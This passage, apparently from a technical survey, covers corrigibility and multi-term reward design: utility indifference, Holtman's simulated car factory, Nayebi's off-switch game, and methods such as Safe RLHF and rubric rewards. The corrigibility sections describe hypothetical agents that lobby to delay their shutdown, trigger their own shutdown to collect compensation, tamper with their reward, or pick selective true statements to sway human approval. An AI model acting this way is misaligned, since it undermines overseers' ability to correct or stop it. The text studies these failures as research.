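$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

The correction makes the case where someone presses the button and the case where no one does equally valuable, whatever the agent has done. The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility merely to change the chance of a press.

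This can also give the agent an incentive to get itself shut down whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button is then left unpressed only on heads, so normal operation appears to be worth 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails too.

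The fourth condition fails as well. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to do so, because the correction compensates it for any loss of $U_S$. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the balancing problem with a simulated car factory. An agent builds ten cars per step and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car or 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide that the agent should stop building petrol cars, and they press a button that changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. The agent can also lobby to delay the button press or bring it forward, but it then builds only nine petrol cars in that step. Lobbying reduces its reward by 2, while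 each step of delay adds 10.

The agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When each lobbying action delayed the press by two or more steps, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime. A reward of 2 for each electric car after the press removed the incentive to lobby, because the factory then produced a reward of 20 per step whether or not the button had been pressed. When the reward per electric car was 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

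The designer would need to know the right balancing amount before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could try to influence their choice. Holtman's solution, which he credits to Armstrong's earlier work, has the agent calculate the amount itself when someone presses the button. He adds this as a safety layer that transforms the agent's original utility function, and he proves that the resulting agents meet all five conditions and a sixth of his own. These agents also have an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer, which addresses the failure with the heavy machinery.

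The proof covers a large set of universes, but excludes hostile ones that contain forces strong enough to break the layer. The simulated agent also predicts its toy world perfectly. A real agent would have to estimate the balancing amount, and the earlier example shows that only a small error is tolerable when manipulation takes little effort.

Holtman reports that two later papers present a more general version of the design with shorter definitions and proofs. One of the papers describes an agent that satisfies every condition but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like. In a forum comment, Holtman explained that his original agents can also be understood as maximising utility in an imagined version of the world. He added that whether the problem is solved depends on which kind of corrigibility people want and what they count as a solution.

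### An impossibility result for one reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single reward cannot produce corrigibility and that five separate terms can. The impossibility result concerns environments with three features:

- The agent can shut itself off, after which it earns 0 for ever.
- It can tamper with its reward, which permanently replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one.
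- Some states are catastrophic for people but earn the agent a positive reward.

An agent that maximises its discounted reward will not shut down if it expects any more reward from continuing. It will tamper with its reward as soon as it can. If it can get a valuable resource only by causing a catastrophe, it will cause one. Nayebi concludes that no single stream of reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment of this kind.

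Much of this conclusion follows from how the environments define the reward. By assumption, shutdown earns no reward and catastrophes earn positive reward. The result therefore doesn't cover reward functions that reward shutdown, as all the remedies above do. These parts of the result show what happens when a reward function omits corrigibility and wrongly rewards catastrophes, and a reward vector could have the same faults.

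The tampering argument is more general because it applies to any genuine reward with a maximum, and it also applies to separate terms. Even an agent with strict priorities would tamper if that could raise the most important term higher than the agent could get it without tampering.

### Five terms and their weights

Nayebi's positive results use the off-switch game, in which an assistant proposes an action to a human. Both have only partial information about the state of the world. The assistant sends a message and can then disable the off switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

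The assistant's reward has five terms. The weights in the last column are an example.

| Term | What it pays | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works; between −1 and 0 | 5 |
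| Task | The usefulness of the result, between −B and B | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum of these terms. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ must decrease down the list and also satisfy three inequalities, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

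The proof works only if $c_{\min}$ is the non-zero score on the low-impact term that is closest to zero. The last inequality is then the earlier condition for a large weight to have the same effect as strict priority, where $2B$ is the largest possible task gain and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest non-zero loss on the safety term.

Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages and has no measured impact. It then maximises the task term within those limits. The proof compares the worst total that a safe choice can earn with the best total for an unsafe one. Take the weights in the table, with $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$:

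| Comparison | Worst total for the safe choice | Best total for the unsafe choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, against acting or shutting itself off | 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 | −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 | 1 |
| Telling the truth, against lying, while waiting | 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| No impact, against the mildest impact, while waiting and truthful | 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 | 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 | 0.5 |

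An assistant that waits for approval scores higher than one that acts without it, even if the first lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, while the second does everything else perfectly. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that has no impact.

The switch-access weight, 7, does not appear in these calculations. Waiting never damages the switch in this game, so an assistant that always waits gets a perfect score on switch access without any incentive from that term. The single-round result would still hold if a designer removed the term.

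### When the terms contain errors

Nayebi's next theorem allows for errors in the reward terms and for a policy that falls short of the best one. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the weighted total and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an impact is at most

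$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the three margins. With margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, the first bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. A combined error of 0.01 therefore allows a failure probability of at most 3.2%.

To guarantee a failure rate below 1% with perfect planning, the designers would have to keep the error in the total below about 0.0008, on a scale where a perfect round scores 17. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins, but it would also multiply the errors in the weighted terms by ten.

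The limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ must also hold for every possible history of the game. In the abstract, Nayebi describes the terms as learned to a small mean-squared error. This is a weaker condition, because an average can be small even when errors in rare cases are large, and an assistant that searches for a high total may find those cases. A low average error on test data would therefore not be enough to apply the theorem.

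### What does the work?

Nayebi calls the five terms "structurally separate", but the assistant maximises a sum with fixed weights, so the earlier objection that a vector agent merely maximises some S(V) applies in full. The theorem would still hold if the assistant received only the total. The assistant waits because the largest term rewards waiting, so the result depends on what the terms reward and how large their weights are.

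Nayebi responds to this point in the version published in February 2026. The terms are added linearly, but the gaps between their weights make the four safety terms dominate the bounded task reward, which Nayebi says avoids the impossibility result. The gaps do produce the right priorities in the single-round game. But the sum is still a scalar reward, so the impossibility result applies unless one of its assumptions is violated.

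One of those assumptions is that the agent can tamper with its reward, which the single-round game does not allow. The later theorem for many rounds allows a wide range of actions, but its proof assumes that every reward stays within fixed bounds, and tampering would violate that assumption. If an assistant with the five-term reward could replace its total with a constant twice the largest genuine total, the impossibility argument would apply to it too.

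The 2026 version adds to the low-impact term a measure that falls if the assistant's values or weights change. This could deter an assistant that judges tampering by its present values, but would not reliably deter one that maximises the reward it will actually receive, because the penalty is limited and the inflated reward from tampering continues for ever. Nayebi writes that the proofs do not depend on which measures the designer includes, so the theorem itself offers no specific protection against tampering.

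The rules of the game also guarantee part of the first condition, because the game moves directly to a shutdown state when the human chooses to switch the assistant off. In the model by Soares and colleagues, by contrast, the agent takes another action after someone presses the button, and the reward has to make it choose to shut down. Nayebi's theorem shows that the assistant will ask for a decision, but it assumes that the assistant cannot ignore the answer.

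The assistant can also still manipulate the human. Once it is waiting and truthful, it chooses among true, low-impact messages to maximise its expected task reward, and the proof includes each message's effect on the human's decision. If the task term is flawed, the assistant has a reason to mention only the facts that favour approval. Soares and colleagues expected similar behaviour from an agent with a penalty for deception, since selecting which true statements to make does not count as lying.

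In the 2026 version, Nayebi answers that the low-impact term blocks true statements that lead people towards irreversible outcomes. Nayebi also suggests measuring the chance that the assistant could be switched off within a set number of steps. But the formula takes the highest chance over everything people and the environment might do, so it would detect a blocked switch, but apparently not a person whom the assistant had persuaded to leave the switch alone.

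Separate terms are still useful because a designer who knows each term's range and weight can check that deference outweighs the task. A single learned score gives no comparable assurance. Developers can also test the truthfulness term separately.

### More than one round

Nayebi extends the result to a game with $T$ rounds, in which the assistant can also create new agents. The theorem meets the fourth condition by defining the action that creates an agent so that the new agent inherits all five terms. This avoids the problem with utility indifference, which let the agent choose whether to preserve obedience but gave it no reason to do so.

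The theorem also requires each of the three margins to satisfy

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\right)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the most that a choice made now could change the total of all later rewards. The smallest margin in the example, for low impact, is

$$\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$$

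This cannot exceed $\alpha_4$, because $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, that is, if γ is below 1/9. The other two margins lower this limit to 1/11, and for the example weights it is 1/117.

With a discount factor of 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. An agent that carries out long tasks needs a discount factor much closer to 1. In the proof accompanying the first version, Nayebi states that discount factors up to 1/3 are possible if the designer raises $\alpha_4$. But the three larger weights must then rise too, which increases the right-hand side. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (cutting off extreme values). But if every total reward lies between $-K$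 and $K$, no margin can exceed $2K$, and the right-hand side is at least $2K$ once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. Nayebi keeps the same condition in the 2026 version.

Small discount factors also make the theorem very sensitive to errors. Its bound on the probability of failure multiplies the error by

$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

For ten rounds and any γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 400 million. The theorem therefore provides almost no information about an assistant with learned terms, except over a few rounds.

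These limits apply to the proof, and an assistant could behave well outside them. But a high discount factor may create a problem. The deference term gives 0 when the assistant makes none of its three moves, which presumably includes every round after shutdown. With the example weights, shutdown would end a reward of 10 per round from deference alone. If one unapproved action could prevent shutdown permanently, it would reduce the deference reward by 20 now but preserve up to 990 later at a discount factor of 0.99. The penalties on the other safety terms would be far too small to outweigh this gain. The reward for deferring would then give the assistant a reason to stay switched on, much like the shutdown reward that was too low.

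One possible repair is to keep awarding the safety terms in full after shutdown, so that the assistant would lose only task reward by being shut down. If the assistant always has a safe option and the terms are exact, large enough weights would keep it safe at any discount factor below 1. For example, with γ = 0.99, $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, the low-impact weight would have to be more than 400 times the task weight. Under these assumptions, the weight gaps can work over many rounds if the designer accounts for the length of the task when setting them.

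The theorem also covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits no failures, the probability that this measure ever rises above λ is at most $\exp(-\lambda^2/2T)$. Nayebi correctly describes this probability as bounded away from 1, but for ten rounds (T = 10) and λ close to 1, the bound is about 95%, which would allow an almost complete loss of control in most games.

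### Benefit and verification

A corrigible assistant can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, switching the assistant off is worth −1, and the human approves every request. The assistant waits for approval and tells the truth, but the worse outcome still happens every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

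Under these assumptions, if the task term averages $g = 0.5$ when the assistant behaves safely in the single-round game, the example weights guarantee a non-negative benefit for any combined error up to about 0.10. The theorem for many rounds guarantees a benefit only if $g$ is at least $B$, the upper limit of the task term, so the assistant would have to achieve the best possible result in every safe situation. Even then, the permitted error is exactly zero. The 2026 version contains the same clause.

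Nayebi also considers an attacker who changes the assistant's values. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions. Such a program could also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi claims the problem becomes tractable over a limited number of steps, because a tester can run the agent repeatedly in simulation.

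The test in the first version's proof adds noise to protect private data, and an agent counts as safe if the average result is below one quarter. But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation. An agent that broke the conditions in 10% of simulations would normally pass the test, and running more simulations would make it more likely to pass.

In November 2025, Nayebi revised the abstract to describe the work as a complete formal solution in the off-switch game, dropping the phrase "first implementable framework for corrigibility". In the 2026 version, Nayebi adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and recommends using the framework to identify which terms developers should learn to estimate.

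## How is a language model's reward split into terms, and what do the scores mean?

A driving simulator can measure a car's speed and collisions, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmful, so developers have to build each term from judgements by people, other models or both. How they collect these judgements determines what a score of 2 or −1 means, which matters because floors, caps and weights all treat scores as quantities.

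### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Developers usually train a reward model on one overall judgement for each pair of answers. This works poorly when, for example, someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so each judge has to decide on their own how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Safe RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. The scheme came from the dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), where the learned helpfulness score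 had no significant correlation with the safety label, so neither could replace the other. Separate questions also made annotators somewhat more consistent, with agreement of 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$ through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

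$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

A second model, the cost model $C$, learns in the same way which of two answers is more harmful, but it also uses the safety labels. Let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. If $y_w$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

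$$-\log\sigma\left(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_w C(y_w)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_l C(y_l)\right)$$

The last two parts push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and the scores of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these parts as comparisons with an imaginary answer that is on the boundary between safe and harmful and scores 0.

Their first formulation maximised helpfulness subject to a cost of at most 0 for every answer. Because this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead. In each training step, the language model answers a batch of prompts and the two models score the answers. A moving average of the costs then raises or lowers a Lagrange multiplier λ, as described earlier, and an update makes answers with a high $R - \lambda C$ more likely. The program divides the update by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not make the step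 too large. Another penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, with new annotations each time, starting from a small model, Alpaca-7B. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, and they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful.

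The new data and the adversarial prompts must account for some of this improvement. A more direct test of splitting used the answers from the first round. Training on annotators' overall preferences alone raised helpfulness notably, but improved harmlessness much less than training with separate terms had. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both aims by less than the adjustable multiplier did. Testing more weights near 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap, since at any moment the adjustable method also maximises a weighted sum.

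Much of the later work kept the two models and changed the constraint or the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including the high-confidence limit discussed earlier and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original training loop to models that handle images as well as text.

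### Passages and attributes

A reward can also record where in an answer an error occurs. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and information missing from the answer as a whole. They trained one reward model for each type of error. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

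$$\sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x, y, j)$$

where $k$ runs over the types of error and $j$ over the segments that reward model $k$ scores.

In one of their examples, a model answers whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first claims, wrongly, that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature. Each sentence scores 0.3 for relevance. The first gets −0.5 for factuality and the second +0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. With equal weights the total is 0.9, and the separate factuality scores also give the model a signal about which sentence was wrong.

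Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same time as to compare four whole answers, and they agreed with each other more when marking errors. Models trained on the three terms made fewer errors of every type than models trained on overall preferences.

Wu and colleagues also tested sentence-by-sentence rewards for toxicity alone, without splitting the reward into terms. They rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. The average toxicity of the worst of four answers to each prompt fell from 0.192 before training to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a model that received one score at the end. The sentence rewards add up to the final score plus a constant, so the two models had essentially the same objective. Rewarding each sentence presumably worked better because it helped the model learn which sentence was at fault.

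Other reward models predict ratings for a list of attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced one called ArmoRM. Its developers took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it and added one linear layer. They trained this layer to minimise the squared error

$$\left\| \mathbf{R}(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \right\|^2$$

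where $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of predicted scores and $\mathbf{r}$ the list of ratings in the data. ArmoRM has 19 such objectives. A second network, called the gate, chooses their weights. As *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) explains, the weights depend on the prompt. For any one prompt ArmoRM therefore computes an ordinary weighted sum, but correctness may count for much more in one conversation than in another. Someone who reads the 19 scores also needs the weights to know why one answer beat another.

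Attribute ratings are expensive to collect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that ArmoRM's linear layer used about 585,000 rated examples. They found a way to use fewer, with a reward model that has one shared network and two output layers. One layer is trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other on attribute ratings with the squared error. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The larger datasets contain 400,000 preference samples and 240,000 rated answers, and the smaller ones contain 40,000 and 20,000.

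| Output layer | Base model | Data | Trained alone (%) | Trained together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Gemma 2B | Larger | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Single score | Gemma 2B | Smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | Larger | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | Smaller | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Attributes | Mistral 7B | Larger | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Attributes | Mistral 7B | Smaller | 66.0 | 79.9 |

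Joint training helped in some cases, but on the benchmark's hard chat questions it made the attribute scores less accurate in two of the four settings, with accuracy falling from 65.1% to 61.0% in one of them. A jointly trained model with 8 billion parameters and 20,000 rated examples matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4%, though its newer base model may have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the shared network. The ratings train it to distinguish several kinds of quality, and the more plentiful pairwise choices correct its overall scoring. When they used the jointly trained model to train a chatbot, using the single score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. Separate terms can therefore improve a reward model even if its final reward is one number.

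### Rules and rubrics

Human judgements go out of date when a company changes its policy, and annotators can misread the policy to begin with. OpenAI researchers found that some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other regions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy into simple statements that another language model could check, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

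$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where most of the features $\phi_i$ are the checker's estimated probabilities that a statement is true.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then chose weights that minimised the average of

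$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

over pairs of answers. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and people had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the checker.

Human evaluators compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human safety judgements:

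| Training | Answers without forbidden content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so the headline result depends on the choice of how to combine them into one number. If a company required at least 99% in the first column, only the model trained on human data would be acceptable. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they did not know which model had written each answer.

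Safe RLHF, fine-grained feedback, ArmoRM and rule-based rewards all date from 2023 or 2024. More recent research writes a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. For a medical question, the rubric might include recommending urgent care and asking about current medication. Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, gives the usual formula,

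$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if a grader, itself a language model, decides that the answer meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that misses only the second criterion scores 0.7. Companies describe their own practice more loosely. OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT's training, for example, speaks of several weighted signals in general terms.

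Lan objects that the formula compresses the vector into one number. He instead sorts the criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and trains on one class at a time. He tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health prompts with rubrics written by experts. Alternating between classes scored higher than using the weighted average at all four model sizes. For the largest model, the score rose from 0.762 to 0.788, and each training step took about half as long.

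Lan suggests that averaging the criteria makes answers' scores more alike and so weakens the training signal. The variance in scores among answers to the same prompt was 0.10 for the averaged criteria and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes. But Lan's training formula calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. That division cancels an overall difference in spread, so the gains probably have some other cause as well.

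A rubric score also depends on the grader. One model that Lan trained with a small grader scored 0.85 with that grader and 0.63 with a larger one. The accuracy of Mu and colleagues' checker similarly depended on model size, rising from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest.

### Where is zero?

A reward model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out, one can add any constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt $x$ without changing a single predicted choice:

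$$\sigma\left([r_1 + C(x)] - [r_2 + C(x)]\right) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

If two answers have harmlessness scores of 2 and 0.5, scores of −8 and −9.5 would fit the data equally well. Both pairs predict that 82% of people find the first answer less harmful. A floor at zero would accept both answers under the first set of scores and reject both under the second. Penalising large scores during training, as Dai and colleagues did in their later rounds, keeps the scores near zero, but zero still has no defined meaning.

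Under a weighted sum, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt. It can change the best policy under floors, caps and maximin. These rules give a vector its advantage over a scalar, but they need information that comparisons alone cannot provide.

The safety labels in Safe RLHF give the cost score a meaningful zero. If the label part of the loss fits well, an answer with a cost of 0 has an even chance of being labelled harmful, and one with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance. This zero is approximate, since the cost model misclassified roughly one answer in seven in the last two rounds. It also depends on the labelling guidelines. One of the 14 harm categories covers controversial and political topics, so a company that wanted its chatbot to discuss politics freely would set the zero differently.

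Another way to set the zero point is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which removes the unknown constant. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. A score above zero then means that people would probably prefer the answer to the reference. A helpfulness score of zero still means something different for each starting model, because a better model produces better references.

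Rubric scores run from 0 to 1 and have no hidden constant. But 0.7 on a demanding rubric may mean a much better answer than 0.7 on an easy one, so a single minimum score for all prompts would be stricter for some than for others.

### What is one point worth?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

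If 95% of raters prefer one answer to another, their scores differ by 2.9. If 70% do, they differ by 0.85. The scale therefore reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. If a reward has one term for neat formatting, on which 95% of raters agree, and another for subtle medical risks, on which 70% agree, then with equal weights a typical difference in formatting counts about three and a half times as much as a typical difference in risk. Clearer guidelines for raters would widen the score differences for risk and so change the balance between the terms without anyone deciding to change it.

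Different kinds of reward model also score on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. The average gap between a better and a worse answer was 4 to 10 points for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Adding the two scores with equal weights would leave ArmoRM with almost no influence.

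Developers can rescale each term to have the same spread, but this assumes that a typical difference matters equally on every term. The fitting method of Mu and colleagues avoids that assumption. Its loss includes the helpfulness score, so the fitted weights grow if the helpfulness model uses larger numbers, and adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt has no effect. But the weights are valid only for that helpfulness model, and they reflect the researchers' rankings of synthetic answers, which may not cover every trade-off in use.

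### Combining scores as probabilities

Once each term has a reference, its scores can be turned into probabilities. Let $z_i$ be an answer's centred score on term $i$, meaning its score minus the reference score. Wang and colleagues call the answer good on that term if people would prefer it to the reference, which has probability $\sigma(z_i)$. They want a model that keeps the habits of the starting model $\pi_0$ but favours answers in proportion to their chance of being good:

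$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$$

Standard training maximises the expected value of some utility $u$, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1, the best solution is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)}$. The two expressions match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. When there are several terms, and judgements on them are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of being good on all of them is a product. Its logarithm is a sum:

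$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(z_i)$$

This is the log-sigmoid transform. Here it is for two answers with centred scores on helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Centred scores | Plain sum | Chance of being good on each term | Chance of being good on both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 2 | 95% and 27% | 26% | −1.36 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 73% and 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

The plain sum is the same for both answers, but the transform gives the balanced one a higher total. The transform acts like a logical "and" because each logarithm is at most 0, so the total can never exceed its lowest term. Raising the first answer's helpfulness from 3 to 30 would improve its total only from −1.36 to −1.31.

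The transform also reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that people prefer to the reference 99% of the time with one preferred 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. Since a reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, the transform removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors.

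Unlike a floor, the transform permits some trade-offs. An answer with centred scores of (10, −1) falls short of the harmlessness reference, but its total of −1.31 is slightly higher than the −1.39 for an answer with (0, 0). The reference levels take the place of weights here. A low reference is easy to exceed, so training soon shifts to improving the other terms.

The independence assumption fails if two terms measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a reward has one term for completeness and another for thoroughness, and an answer has a 73% chance of being good on each. If the two judgements always agree, the chance of being good on both is also 73%, but the formula gives 53% because it counts the same weakness twice.

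Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness together. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both terms. The transform produced more successes than the best weighted sum they found, however far they let the model move from its starting point, and the scores on the two terms were more balanced. This measure of success, like the transform, rewards answers that are good on both terms, so it suits the method. A designer who valued great helpfulness above balance might have judged the models differently. In a test on helpfulness alone, neither centring the scores nor applying the log-sigmoid improved the results by itself.

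### Testing weights with lotteries

Any set of weights implies which risks are worth taking, and designers can check whether people agree. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, imagines a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order. But a drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of

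$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

so the agent would rather take this drive than stay parked. Few people would accept a crash on one trip in ten.

With these rewards, the agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the chance of a crash is one in six. A designer can work in the opposite direction by asking people for the crash probability $p$ at which they would be indifferent, and then setting the penalty to

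$$\frac{10(1-p)}{p}$$

For a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty is 9,990. Knox warns that some training programs clip extreme rewards, which would undo this calculation.

Knox and his co-authors applied a simpler test to published rewards for self-driving cars, nearly all of them sums of several terms. Seven of the nine rewards they could analyse gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. This can happen when a car earns points for progress. If it gains 1 point for each of four steps and loses 1 for the crash, it ends with 3 points, while the parked car has none. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, which may be part of the reason such weights persist.

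The lottery test reveals a more basic problem with language models' rewards. Suppose a good answer scores 3, a refusal 0 and a dangerous answer −5. A model that gives dangerous answers 10% of the time and good ones otherwise averages 2.2, so training would favor it over a model that always refuses. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, −5 means only that about 99% of people prefer the refusal. An insulting answer and one that helps to cause a massacre could both score −5, because nearly everyone would prefer a refusal to either. Wang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry scores are not automatically utilities.

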